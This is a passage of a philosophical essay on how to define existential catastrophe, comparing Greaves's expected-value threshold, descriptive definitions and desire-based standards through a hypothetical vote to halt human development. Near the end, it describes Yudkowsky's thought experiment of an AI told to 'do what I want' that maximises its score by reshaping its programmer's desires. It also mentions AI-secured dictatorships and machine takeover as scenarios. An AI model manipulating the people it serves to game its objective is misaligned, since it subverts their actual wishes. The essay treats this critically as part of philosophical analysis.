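With a threshold of 90 per cent, for example, C must leave less than a tenth of the earlier expected value. All this assumes that extinction would be very bad, and anyone who denies that needs a different benchmark.

Supposing that an event happens is different from learning that it has happened. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that advanced AI has made impossible to overthrow. Only its inner circle knows this, so everyone else still has reason to hope. If people discovered the truth, their estimate of humanity's prospects would collapse, but the takeover had already ruined those prospects. Greaves therefore calculates EV(C) by counterfactual imaging, which includes what C would cause but not what C would merely be evidence for. Supposing that people make the discovery does not make the regime more likely to be permanent, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe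 and the discovery is not.

Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. Without this requirement, a sadist creating an astronomical number of people this century and torturing them all could count as an existential catastrophe, even if everything went back to normal after 2200. She considers that case unrealistic and excludes it to keep attention on the dangers people actually worry about.

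The inequality does not fix the value function, which might come from what people want, from what rational agents would agree to or, for a realist, from moral facts. Greaves also leaves the threshold open. She suggests 90 per cent but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable, and she thinks some vagueness is desirable because the concept is vague. Cremer and Kemp see the vagueness as a defect, and ask how severe the destruction of value has to be before it counts. People often seem to have a high threshold in mind. For instance, a commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* says that being confined to worlds less than 10 per cent as good as the alternative would count as an existential catastrophe.

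### The chosen settlement

Suppose that, after years of open debate, humanity votes on whether to halt its development by permanently fixing population, technology and institutions at a comfortable level. Everyone has heard the arguments on both sides, no one has deceived or threatened the voters, and nearly all of them vote in favour. The halt works, and people live pleasantly until the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now. Without the halt, humanity would have had a 50% chance of early extinction and a 50% chance of a vast, flourishing future across many star systems.

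This is a harder case than a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion. A critic of the religious world can say that the believers are mistaken about their god, but the people who chose the settlement need not be wrong about any fact. Their world also doesn't look like a catastrophe, and Convergence Analysis has asked whether an existential catastrophe has to look like one.

Under Bostrom's fourfold scheme, the settlement counts as permanent stagnation, and so as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp object that this puts a billion years of sustainable and equitable life in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war. They say many people would probably find it unintuitive to treat the two as equivalent, which is a plausible guess about public opinion.

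Applying Greaves's inequality requires a value function. The table shows three, with numbers invented for illustration. Total welfare adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. The mixed standard counts both welfare and whether people live in the way they have chosen. The last standard measures only how well a future satisfies the wishes of the people who voted. Early extinction has a value of 0 under all three.

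| Standard | Flourishing future | Settlement | Expected value without the settlement | Expected value with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 10 | 98 per cent lost |
| Mixed | 100 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 60 per cent lost |
| Choosers' wishes | 100 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 80 per cent gained |

Forethought explains numbers like these by comparing certainties with gambles. By the mixed standard, having the settlement for certain is as good as a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of the flourishing future and an 80 per cent chance of extinction. By total welfare, the settlement is worth only a 1 per cent chance of flourishing. This figure is generous to the settlement, since Forethought thinks a flourishing civilisation spread across the galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as one that never left the solar system. The voters, however, would want at least a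 90 per cent chance of flourishing before they gambled. The actual chance is 50 per cent, so they choose the settlement, even though they would prefer the flourishing future if it were certain.

The vote is an existential catastrophe if judged by total welfare, but a large gain, and arguably an existential eucatastrophe, if judged by the voters' wishes. The odds of extinction, the number of people who would live in each future, how happy they would be and what the voters want are the same in every row of the table, so somebody who knew all of this would still have to decide which row to use.

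By the mixed standard, the verdict also depends on the threshold. A loss of 60 per cent makes the vote an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50 per cent but not if it is 90 per cent. Two people could agree on all the facts, and on exactly how good each future would be, and still disagree about whether the vote was an existential catastrophe. This disagreement has nothing to do with moral realism, and they could resolve it by stating their thresholds.

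Other value functions are easy to check, because at even odds the expected value without the settlement is half the value of the flourishing future:

| Value of the settlement, as a share of the flourishing future | Verdict on the vote |
|---|---|
| Below 5 per cent | existential catastrophe at either threshold |
| From 5 to 25 per cent | existential catastrophe only at the 50 per cent threshold |
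| From 25 to 50 per cent | a loss, or no change at exactly 50, but not an existential catastrophe |
| Above 50 per cent | a gain |

Even people who care only about welfare can end up in different rows. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses theories on which value always increases with total welfare but never passes an upper limit. These theories have some intuitive appeal, because in a world of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, it hardly seems worth accepting a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction for a small chance of something even better. One function with this shape is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises steeply from 0 and then flattens out just below 1. If the value of a future is tanh(welfare/10), the flourishing future is worth almost exactly 1 and the settlement 0.76, so the vote raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.76. If the value is instead tanh(welfare/100),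 which flattens out later, the settlement is worth only 0.1 and the vote destroys 80 per cent of the expected value.

The date of the evaluation also matters. The figures in the first table assume that nobody yet expects the vote to pass. Suppose that by the day before, everyone thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of passing. By total welfare, the expected value has then already fallen to 59, and it falls to 10 when the vote passes. That loss of 83 per cent is below the higher threshold. Greaves discusses the extreme version, in which everyone has known about a permanent dictatorship since it began in 2010. Relative to the evidence available in 2023, the takeover destroys no expected value, because people have already taken it into account. One answer she offers is to judge a past event by the evidence people had before it happened or became inevitable.

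When the verdict depends on the choosers' wishes, it is especially easy to change by influencing people's attitudes. Suppose that before the debate most people found a permanent halt stifling, and their wishes gave it a value of 4. If someone had imposed the halt then, the expected value by their wishes would have fallen from 50 to 4, a loss of 92 per cent. After the debate, the same halt counts as a gain. That may be the right result if good arguments changed people's minds, but the numbers would be the same if a drug in the water supply had changed them.

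## Trying a definition without value words

A definition of existential catastrophe could ignore both what people want and what is good. Whether an event qualified would then depend only on facts, so anti-realists could use the definition without first finding a standard of value. A drug in the water supply that changed people's desires could not change whether a permanent halt counted as a catastrophe. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her in correspondence that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. It might make existential risk easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage explicit value judgements, and it might be more stable, since people with different values could still agree on which events qualified.

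The only purely descriptive definitions Greaves finds in the literature are based on premature extinction. Three others are worth trying. An existential catastrophe might be an event after which humanity never reaches technological maturity, which is how Bostrom defines one of his four classes. It might instead be the permanent loss of most of humanity's options, or the permanent loss of human control over the future.

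### Premature extinction

Greaves starts her definition of extinction with the obvious candidate, the extinction of the human species, and revises it. She first adds "premature", then replaces "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" to allow for successors to humans. She thinks humans are special because they have a greater capacity for wellbeing than most other animals, and because their intelligence has given them technology, large populations and some prospect of settling space.

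The words "on Earth" are wrong in two ways. If people built good settlements on other planets and the Earth later became uninhabitable, there would be no intelligent life on Earth, but nothing terrible might have happened. And if all life from Earth died out while unrelated aliens flourished elsewhere, this should still count as a catastrophe. Greaves therefore replaces "on Earth" with "Earth-originating".

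Greaves's definition is descriptive, except perhaps for the word "premature", but she chose nearly every word by asking which losses would matter. Bostrom requires intelligence but not sentience, so his world of unfeeling machines counts as a flawed realization under his scheme but as an extinction under Greaves's definition. The obvious way to choose between the two is to ask whether a future without feeling is worth having.

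Even with sentience included, the definition does not quite match Greaves's own judgements. She imagines a case in which unfeeling machines take over, humanity dies out, and the machines then create large numbers of beings with good lives. She thinks this need not be an existential catastrophe, although intelligent, sentient life from Earth would have been extinct for a time. Bostrom, by contrast, counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including any that turn out to be fairly harmless, so that nobody has to assess humanity's successors first. He points out that a new intelligent species might evolve after humanity's death, as Earth could stay habitable for another billion years or so, but that this species might lack the qualities we have reason to value.

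"Premature" needs a meaning too. Whether humanity dies prematurely in the chosen settlement, which lasts until the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, depends on which meaning one picks:

| What "premature" means | Is the settlement's end premature? |
|---|---|
| Before technological maturity | yes |
| Much sooner than humanity could have lasted | yes |
| Before a stated date, such as 2100 | no |
| Sooner than would be good | depends on how good the alternatives are |

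Only the last meaning uses a value word. But anyone who prefers one of the others needs a reason, which is likely to be an opinion about how long humanity's future ought to be.

Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, uses the second meaning to argue that a separate category for permanent disasters short of extinction is unnecessary. Most such disasters confine humanity to Earth, where it will die out much sooner than if it had spread through the universe. On Arepo's view, nearly all the lost value comes from this early extinction rather than from the poorer lives people lead in the meantime. If that is right, an extinction-only definition covers far more than it seems to, including a tyranny that lasts until a supervolcano kills everyone.

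This is ingenious, but it has problems. Arepo concedes that it does not work for a totalitarian government that rules the universe until the end. It also still dates the catastrophe to the eruption instead of the takeover. The claim that most of the loss lies in the early death is itself a value judgement. Someone who cares more about how people live than how many people there are would blame the tyranny for what it did to its subjects.

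Greaves thinks that extinction-only definitions remain too narrow. The cases they omit are generally ones in which the future population is much smaller than it could have been, or its people much worse off. She adds that these definitions may also include events that are not very bad. It is unclear how bad extinction is under "person-affecting" theories, in which what matters is how events affect particular people, and people never being born may be no loss. Extinction may not be bad under theories that give strong priority to preventing suffering either. Some writers think that an early end to humanity would be good overall because of what humans do to other species. For people with these views, an extinction-only definition would count as a catastrophe an event that they do not consider one.

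### Extinction in American law and in a forecasting tournament

Despite these problems, people who need a working definition have often chosen extinction. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which had support from both parties and required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of the largest risks (Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (U.S. Code 2022).

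The definition has no threshold or date, and it doesn't explain who counts as human. It also lacks the first of Greaves's repairs. Since humanity is certain to die out eventually, there is always potential for an outcome that results in extinction, although nobody is likely to read the Act that literally. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) is the RAND report of the assessment that the Act required, and its contents list includes a section on differing interpretations of human extinction.

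Permanent tyranny and unrecovered collapse fall outside the Act's definition of existential risk. They might come under global catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". This definition also lacks a numerical threshold, and it uses value words. "Harm" is one, and "set back" implies that civilisation ought to be going in some direction. The Act's examples of threats are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. An official who wanted to add a permanent world dictatorship would have to argue that it harms civilisation. The case for adding the chosen settlement would be even harder to make, because it stops civilisation from advancing but does not send it backwards.

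The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, used a more exact definition. Its 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events across many fields. According to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, they were asked for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 or 2100. They were also asked about catastrophes, defined as the death of more than 10 per cent of humans within five years.

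Under the tournament's threshold of 5,000, humanity could count as extinct while thousands of people were still alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, on which humans are extinct only when no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive, and it distinguishes this from the loss of a population that can reproduce itself. A group of 4,000 survivors might die out or recover. Counting them as extinct makes the tournament's definition somewhat less accurate, but it allows a census to determine whether the definition has been met.

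That precision makes the forecasts easier to reuse. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which mentions the threshold in a footnote, combines them with other forecasts to estimate the probability that a genetically engineered pandemic would cause extinction if one occurred. The estimate is 0.2 per cent using the superforecasters' figures and 3.9 per cent using the experts'. Doing the same calculation with forecasts of a "dismally flawed" future would require the forecasters to agree first on what counts as dismal.

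The organisers also had to decide who counts as human. Williams, in another post written with the institute, reports the rule they used for questions about when humanity would die out and how many people were still to be born. A creature is human if any one of three conditions holds:

- a chain of live births connects it to people alive in 2022;
- it could have viable offspring with those people;
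- at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors from 2022 would identify it as *Homo*.

This rule is broader than Greaves's definition in some cases and narrower in others. Happy, intelligent digital minds would not be human, so humanity would be extinct if they replaced us, even if everybody had chosen the change. But if our biological descendants evolved over millions of years into animals without language, they would still be human, because the chain of births would be unbroken. Biologists could apply the rule without discussing ethics, but it would give them no reason to care about the result.

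The tournament also left out most of what distinguishes existential catastrophe from extinction. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the researchers, explains that the team split existential catastrophe into extinction and the death of at least a tenth of the world's population. Neither category would include the chosen settlement or a permanent tyranny that took power without killing that many people.

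These omissions make the figures easy to misread. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1 per cent, while Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in six. Hadshar notes that Ord's definition is strictly broader and that his dates differ, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report Ord's one in six as the chance of extinction.

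The forecasters agreed on a definition but still disagreed about the risks. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, against the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Both groups were estimating the probability of the same event, so different opinions about what makes a future good cannot explain the gap.

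### Never reaching technological maturity

Bostrom uses "technological maturity" to mean nearly the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. A definition of existential catastrophe based on this term covers more than extinction. Bostrom expects a mature civilisation to be able to send self-replicating probes to settle space, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds. It only has to be capable of doing these things easily and quickly if it decided to.

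Defining an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently prevents technological maturity covers early extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding, and a world government that blocks new technology for ever. But the definition misses every disaster that is compatible with advanced technology. It would exclude a tyranny that funded research until it reached maturity, even if its subjects suffered just as much as those of a tyranny that counted because it banned research. Bostrom therefore also needs his two normative classes.

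The chosen settlement counts as permanent stagnation, whatever anyone values. Suppose that everyone who lives before or after the vote would judge the settlement to be the best possible future if they knew all the facts and reflected for as long as they liked. Suppose also that moral realism is true and the moral facts favour the settlement. It would still be an existential catastrophe, because Bostrom stipulates that stagnation is one.

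Arepo gives a related example. On a "totalising" view of population, a future is better the more happy lives it contains, so there is a strong reason to settle the stars. If everyone stopped believing this, humanity might live happily on Earth until the sun died, yet the change of belief would count as an existential catastrophe under the standard terminology. Arepo holds a totalising view but still calls this terminology "needlessly biasing", because using it means rejecting one side of an open debate in ethics.

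Bostrom uses an analogy to explain why a long and comfortable halt does not impress him. A rocket can stay on its launch pad for a long time before wind and weather destroy it, and a rocket in space can travel for a very long time. A rocket in mid-air will soon run out of fuel, and hovering would only delay the crash. Bostrom thinks humanity is now in mid-air and should aim for a sustainable trajectory instead of a state in which it could remain for a while. The analogy works well against people who mistake hovering for safety, but less well against the voters in the chosen settlement, because they have found a way to land and do not want to go to space.

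Whether the settlement counts as permanent stagnation depends on when humanity chooses it. Suppose humanity first develops every feasible technology and only then votes to live as people do in the settlement, with the same population, comforts and institutions. Humanity has reached maturity, so this is not permanent stagnation. It might be a flawed realization or a subsequent ruination, but to decide that we would have to judge how good the settlement is. The two worlds could contain the same lives for the same billion years, but the first would be an existential catastrophe by stipulation, while classifying the second would require a value judgement.

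The same applies to the collective euthanasia that Bostrom's note allows for after long deliberation. However well people deliberated, its classification would depend on when they chose it. If they chose it before reaching maturity, it would be human extinction in Bostrom's sense, and so an existential catastrophe. If they chose it afterwards, it would not count as human extinction in that sense, because another note excludes extinctions that happen once humanity has achieved its full capabilities.

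In the note itself, though, Bostrom is concerned with the quality of the deliberation, and he stresses the need for conditions that would help us "find the truth about central normative issues eventually". The note does not contradict his classification, since he denies that an existential catastrophe is always bad. But for the same reason, classifying the chosen settlement as an existential catastrophe leaves open whether the voters made a mistake, and anyone who wants to say that they did will need a standard of value.

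Cremer and Kemp argue that Bostrom's definition already contains a particular moral view, because it specifies desirable futures in terms of technological maturity. They credit him with being open about this, since readers can more easily reject or correct for explicit values than for values hidden behind an abstract word like "potential". They also ask why people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality should dread a long future without industry.

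Even "economic productivity" is less neutral than it sounds. To compare an economy that builds cathedrals with one that builds computers, economists need a common scale for their products, and they normally use prices, which depend partly on what people want. Those wants are facts about people, so a definition that refers to them can still be descriptive. But what counts as an existential catastrophe could then change with people's tastes, which is one of the things a descriptive definition was supposed to prevent.

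### Losing most options

Bostrom values technology largely for what it would allow humanity to do. One might therefore leave technology out and define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently removes most of the futures open to humanity. This is close to Cremer and Kemp's reading of Ord, on which our potential is the entire set of possible futures. Extinction removes nearly all of humanity's possible futures, and a permanent tyranny seems to remove most of them whether or not it has advanced technology.

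A tyranny with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown does not strictly remove any future, however. It only makes most of them very unlikely. To include it, we need a measure of options that takes account of probability. One that uses no value words comes from information theory. If *p* is the probability of each possible future, the effective number of futures is

N = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

When all the futures are equally likely, N is the number of futures. It falls as probability concentrates on a few of them.

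Suppose humanity faces 100 equally likely futures, one of which is a permanent dictatorship, so N is 100. After a takeover, the dictatorship has a probability of 99 per cent and the other 99 futures share the remaining 1 per cent equally. N falls to about 1.1, so humanity has lost almost 99 per cent of its effective options, although all 100 futures are still possible.

The formula would give the same result if the future with a 99 per cent probability were free and flourishing, because nothing in it distinguishes the two futures. By this definition, making a wonderful future almost certain would be an existential catastrophe.

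One could reply that an option is something people are able to choose, not just something that might happen. People in a flourishing world would still have many choices, while the subjects of a dictatorship would have few. But removing a choice can also be an improvement, as it would be if humanity made it permanently impossible for anyone to start a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp observe that people who talk about keeping options presumably mean the morally valuable ones.

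The definition also needs a way to count options. In the chosen settlement, nobody can change the population, the technology or the institutions, but people can still write songs, plant gardens and fall in love. If every possible history of songs and gardens is a separate option, the settlement keeps more options than anyone could list. The vote removes most of humanity's options only if we group futures by features such as population and technology and ignore the rest. Listing the features that count would make the definition descriptive, but the choice of features would still need defending. Keeping options open may be a good policy for people who disagree about values, but they would first have to agree on which options to count.

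### Losing control of the future

The last candidate defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of human control over the future. It would appeal to someone who worries that machines might take over but keep humans alive, since such a takeover is not extinction and might not prevent technological maturity. It also seems to explain what is wrong with losing options, because people who control their future can decide which options to give up.

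But a permanent dictatorship may leave the future under human control. Greaves describes a regime that advanced AI has made impossible to overthrow. Its inner circle is human and has more control over the future than any government in history. To count this as a catastrophe, the definition has to specify whose control matters. It could require that most people have a share in control. That requirement is still descriptive, but it expresses a democratic ideal and makes the definition harder to apply. For most of history, most people have had little say in what happened to the world, so it is unclear how much control they have to lose.

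It is also unclear what sort of control would be enough. In Scott Alexander's electric-shock society, no citizen can stop the shocks alone, because the others would kill anyone who tried, but all of them together could stop tomorrow. The citizens have lost control individually but kept it collectively. Bostrom describes more realistic dangers of this kind, such as a race to settle space in which rivals burn up resources just to stay ahead. Such a race could ruin the future without anyone taking control away from humanity.

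Greaves's reasoning about successors implies that losing control need not be bad either. Someone who calls a takeover by another species a catastrophe, even if the new species and the remaining humans all have excellent lives, is treating human control as valuable in itself. Many people may well think it is, but this is another value judgement.

The chosen settlement makes it hard to say when people must have control. Those who vote have more control than any earlier generation, because they settle the basic conditions of human life for a billion years, but people born later can't change those conditions at all. Humanity does not lose control by voting if the definition refers to the people alive at the vote, but almost all of humanity does if it refers to everyone who ever lives. It is also unclear whether later generations lack control in any important sense if they would have voted the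 same way. One could stipulate answers to these questions, but that would not persuade anyone who already had a view on whether the living have a right to bind their descendants.

### Moving the disagreement

A purely descriptive definition can therefore cover more than extinction, by fixing a level of technology, a list of features or an electorate. According to Greaves, people arrive at such definitions by starting with an evaluative one and replacing some of its value words with descriptions that they believe pick out the important actual cases. They rely on their own beliefs about what is good and how the world works, so someone with different beliefs may think the new definition picks out the wrong events.

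Making a definition descriptive in this way usually narrows it. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scientific review, gives Bostrom's definition, notes that it includes irrecoverable collapse and "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios", and then explicitly restricts the term "existential risk" to extinction. That is reasonable in a review of what could kill everyone. Greaves accepts that narrowing can help people concentrate on the cases they think most important, and mentions that one could go further, for instance by requiring that the catastrophe result from badly managed new technology. The drawback is that the definition applies to fewer cases and becomes more complicated.

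She is not convinced by either of the advantages first given for a descriptive definition. Scientists who want to avoid value judgements can leave the concept of existential catastrophe evaluative and study particular events that seem likely to fall under it, such as AI being used to make a regime permanent. She also thinks a descriptive definition would only shift moral disagreement from which events qualify to how bad they are.

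In the case of the chosen settlement, two people who adopt Bostrom's definition of permanent stagnation must agree that the vote is an existential catastrophe, but one may campaign against it while the other looks forward to it. This would be no problem for forecasters, who only need to know what they are forecasting. It would be awkward for anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing existential catastrophes, because the fact that something was an existential catastrophe would no longer be a reason to prevent it.

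Cremer and Kemp want to separate the two kinds of disagreement. They propose dividing the field into four areas of study:

- extinction risks, or what could cause humanity to die out;
- catastrophic risks, or what could cause global disasters;
- extinction ethics, or how good or bad human extinction would be;
- existential ethics, or how good or bad different forms of society would be.

They think the study of risks is suited to scientific analysis while the ethics is more philosophical, and that scientists need not wait for philosophers to finish. They would also prefer scientists to study *Homo sapiens* instead of intelligent life in general, partly because researchers can ask living people what sort of future they want. They do not expect to separate the science from the ethics completely, because they think risk analysis will always be partly subjective and deciding whether a measure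 against a risk is proportionate will take some debate about existential ethics.

This is good advice for people who study asteroids or pandemics, but it does not yield a value-free definition of existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp do not claim that it does, since they leave the question of what counts as an existential risk to existential ethics. Political scientists could estimate how likely a permanent dictatorship is and how long it would last without judging it good or bad. But they could do the same for a permanent democracy, so explaining why only the dictatorship counts as a catastrophe requires a value judgement about the two.

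## Taking the standard from what people want

Someone who rejects independent moral facts can base a value function on what people want. Cotton-Barratt and Ord do this, at least on a literal reading, when they explain "value" as whatever we care about, and they think "desirable" works the same way in Bostrom's definition. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that makes us lose most of what we want and could otherwise expect to get. To quantify this loss, a subjectivist has to decide whose wants count, at what time, and whether to use people's actual wants or the ones they would have after learning and reflection.

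Decision theory already has a definition of catastrophe along these lines. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, discusses a proposal by the philosopher Martin Peterson. Let uᵢ measure how desirable an agent *i* finds each outcome, and pick a threshold *n* for that agent. An outcome *o* is catastrophic, according to *i*, if and only if

uᵢ(*o*) ≤ *n*

The agent can be a person, a group or a whole society. Stefánsson observes that a toddler's death is typically a catastrophe for its parents but not for society, and that a train accident that killed 155 people was a catastrophe for Austria but not for the world. An anti-realist can accept all this, since it requires only facts about what agents prefer. The drawback is that an event can be a catastrophe only relative to some agent's preferences.

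Peterson's simplest definition compares an outcome's value with a fixed floor, whereas Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure how much expected value is lost. Measured by total welfare, the chosen settlement is worth 10, extinction 0 and the flourishing future 1,000. If the floor is 0, the settlement is not a catastrophe, although by the same figures the vote destroys 98 per cent of the future's expected value. Peterson also considers measuring how far an outcome falls short of the highest available expected utility, which is much closer to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's approach. Here the highest is 500, so the settlement falls 490 short.

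### Whose wants count

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes the simplest kind of subjectivism as the view that one outcome is morally better than another if and only if you prefer it. Each speaker would then apply "existential catastrophe" according to their own preferences, as they do with "delicious". Someone who cares only about total welfare would be right to say that the vote for the settlement was an existential catastrophe, and a contented voter would be right to deny it.

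Many wants are also about the person who has them. Forethought points out that people want to avoid starving much more than they want people in general to avoid it. Someone might care about little except that they, their friends and their family live well, provided that the rest of the future isn't abjectly bad. The settlement is about as good as things get by that standard. Forethought doubts that many of its readers are like this, but it suspects that most people today have no ranking of futures precise enough to express in numbers. If so, their standard doesn't determine what share of expected value an event destroys, and Greaves's inequality can't be applied to it.

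More careful versions of subjectivism replace "you" with "we". David Lewis gives one in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), where he proposes that something is a value just in case we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He then asks who "we" are. According to Nolan, in *What Would Lewis Do?*, the answer may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions. "We" can mean everyone if everyone would value the same things, but it means only the speaker if nobody else would value what he does.

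This is a sensible rule for the word "we" in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's explanation, but it means nobody can tell how many people a claim about existential catastrophe applies to without knowing how far human dispositions agree. Lewis's theory also might not supply a value function. Nolan quotes Lewis's conviction that values are so "diverse and incommensurable" that even God could not pursue some without betraying others. A follower of Lewis could say that the settlement lacks many valuable things, and perhaps that it is much worse than the flourishing future, without being able to say that it is 98 per cent worse.

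One could instead take the standard from the people who make the choice. As Stefánsson notes, applying Peterson's definition to a society means assuming that the society has a collective preference. Somebody has to construct that preference, which is harder than the near-unanimous vote for the settlement makes it look. Suppose one voter in ten loathed the idea of a permanent halt while the rest mildly preferred it. Whether the group wanted the halt, and how much, would depend on how much weight to give the loathing of a few against the mild approval of many. Facts about what each person wants do not determine that weight.

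Counting everyone who will ever live sounds fairer, since people born later have to live with the result, but the vote affects who will be born. Suppose we judge each future by the wishes of its own inhabitants, and people in either future would be delighted with theirs. Both futures then score 100. Extinction leaves nobody to ask, so we have to stipulate its score of 0. Without the settlement, humanity has an even chance of flourishing or going extinct, for an expected score of 50. With the settlement, the expected score is 100, so the vote doubles the expected value of humanity's future.

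Now suppose everyone who might live in either future gets an equal say about both. The flourishing future would contain a hundred times as many people as the settlement. They would rate their own world at 100 and the settlement at 2, while the settlers would rate the settlement at 100 and the flourishing future at 40. On average, the flourishing future scores about 99 and the settlement about 3, and the vote destroys 94 per cent of the expected value. The vote now counts as an existential catastrophe rather than a large gain, because the people it prevents from existing have a say. Forethought remarks that people who don't exist can't complain about their nonexistence. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should complain on their behalf, and a subjectivist can't resolve this by consulting everyone's wants, because they disagree about who should be included in "everyone".

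### When they count

The voters in the chosen settlement prefer it to an even chance of flourishing or extinction, so their vote must raise expected value by the standard of what they want on the day. The same is true of any group that agrees on the odds and chooses consistently. Its choice cannot be an existential catastrophe by the standard of what it wanted at the time.

A shifting standard extends this to all later generations by judging each period by what people want at the time. By this standard, none of Ord's desired dystopias would be a catastrophe. Scott Alexander's electric-shock society would be one, but only until somebody made the citizens enjoy the shocks. Forethought gives a less fanciful example. People may one day be able to design digital minds that never complain and enjoy their servitude, though the servitude might still be bad. A shifting standard implies that it would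 not be bad, and that designing the minds to enjoy servitude would completely remedy any problem with it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, shows what is wrong with such a standard in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He imagines a programmer who builds an AI to follow the principle "Do what I want". The AI's score depends on how strongly the programmer wants something and how much of it exists:

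| What the programmer wants | What exists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 of X | 20 |
| X, weakly | 30 of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 of Y | 60 |

If X is hard to produce and Y is easy to produce, the AI does best by altering the programmer to crave Y and then making a great deal of it. Y might be iron atoms, which are very stable. Forbidding the AI to alter the programmer does not help, because talking to people alters them too. Yudkowsky says we do not judge futures this way. If we did, we would be eager for someone to make us want something easy to produce.

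Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", an ordinary calculator works out what 2 + 3 is. The other works out what it will itself display when someone presses "2 + 3", so whatever it displays is correct. Judging each future by what its inhabitants want is like using the second calculator, since any future can be the right answer if it produces inhabitants who approve of it. Yudkowsky thinks moral judgement is like the first. Each of us carries around a fixed question that none of us could write down in full, though he sketches it with examples such as "What will save my people?" and "How can we all have more fun?" To say that we should do something is to say that it answers this question.

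One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests repairing the AI by defining human values as what people wanted before it was switched on. Applied to existential catastrophe, this fixed standard means judging every future by the attitudes people hold now, even futures in which everyone's attitudes are different. A drug in the water supply could make people love a permanent tyranny, but it could not change what they wanted beforehand. A fixed standard therefore passes the test that nobody should be able to change a verdict merely by changing people's minds. It also lets an anti-realist say, much as a realist would, that the tyranny would be terrible even if everybody came to approve of it.

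This approach has the obvious drawback of judging everything that comes later by the present generation's tastes. Another commenter asks Yudkowsky's readers to imagine that they were born in 1800 and travelled to the present. They might have refused to listen to any modern argument against slavery because they thought nobody who made such arguments deserved to be taken seriously. A standard fixed in 1800 could have counted much of what we regard as moral progress as a loss, and we have no special reason to think our own century is a better time to fix one.

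Yudkowsky answered this in an exchange with Toby Ord. Ord had summarised Yudkowsky's view as "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected the summary, and Ord asked what he meant instead, using the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Ord asked whether her fixed question is about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky replied that the question includes its own responsiveness to arguments, and that "should", as people ordinarily use it, refers to what the arguments would lead her to value. On this view, Mary makes moral progress if she changes because of something in her existing outlook, but a hostile AI that reprogrammed her brain would harm her, and something other than "should" would then direct her actions.

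This is a better standard than people's present tastes. It also distinguishes voters who were persuaded to accept the settlement by open debate from voters who were drugged into accepting it, even if both groups started with the same attitudes and ended with the same attitudes. Attitudes formed through debate may count as a development of the old ones, whereas the drug would have replaced the old ones.

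The line between development and replacement is hard to draw. Mary might now approve of a second outlook and, once she held it, approve of a third that she does not approve of now. Ord asked whether two good changes would then have made a bad one. Yudkowsky called such a change progress, and remarked that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation. But a slow slide into a contented and permanent tyranny could have the same structure, with each generation endorsing the next step even though the first would be appalled by the outcome. Calling one of these progress and the other a catastrophe therefore requires a reason beyond the approval of each step.

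Another objection is that fixing the standard does not justify it. In the 1989 symposium, Michael Smith considers someone who cares about justice and explains that, by his actual attitudes, he would dislike himself in any situation where he had stopped caring about it. Smith finds this unsatisfying because the self who had stopped caring could likewise say that he would dislike himself if he cared. Similarly, people alive today could fix a standard by which the settlement is an existential catastrophe, and the settlers could fix one by which star-faring expansion is. Each group would be right by its own standard, and both standards would be stable.

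Philippa Foot, whom Smith is answering, did not think we need to worry about this. The citizens of Leningrad defended their city through a terrible siege, and were not troubled that their devotion depended on the accident of living there. Foot suggested that moral people might be like volunteers who band together to fight for liberty and truth. Smith replies that a Leningrader would have no grounds for disapproving of a Berliner who loved Berlin. He thinks we are right to panic if caring about justice is like loving Leningrad, because we could then dislike people who don't care about justice but couldn't think they were making a mistake.

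For defining existential catastrophe, Foot's argument is stronger than Smith's. People who love humanity's prospects can say what would count as losing them, just as the besieged citizens could say what would count as losing Leningrad. Smith does show, however, that they could not call a contented settler mistaken merely for loving something else.

### Wants as they would be after reflection

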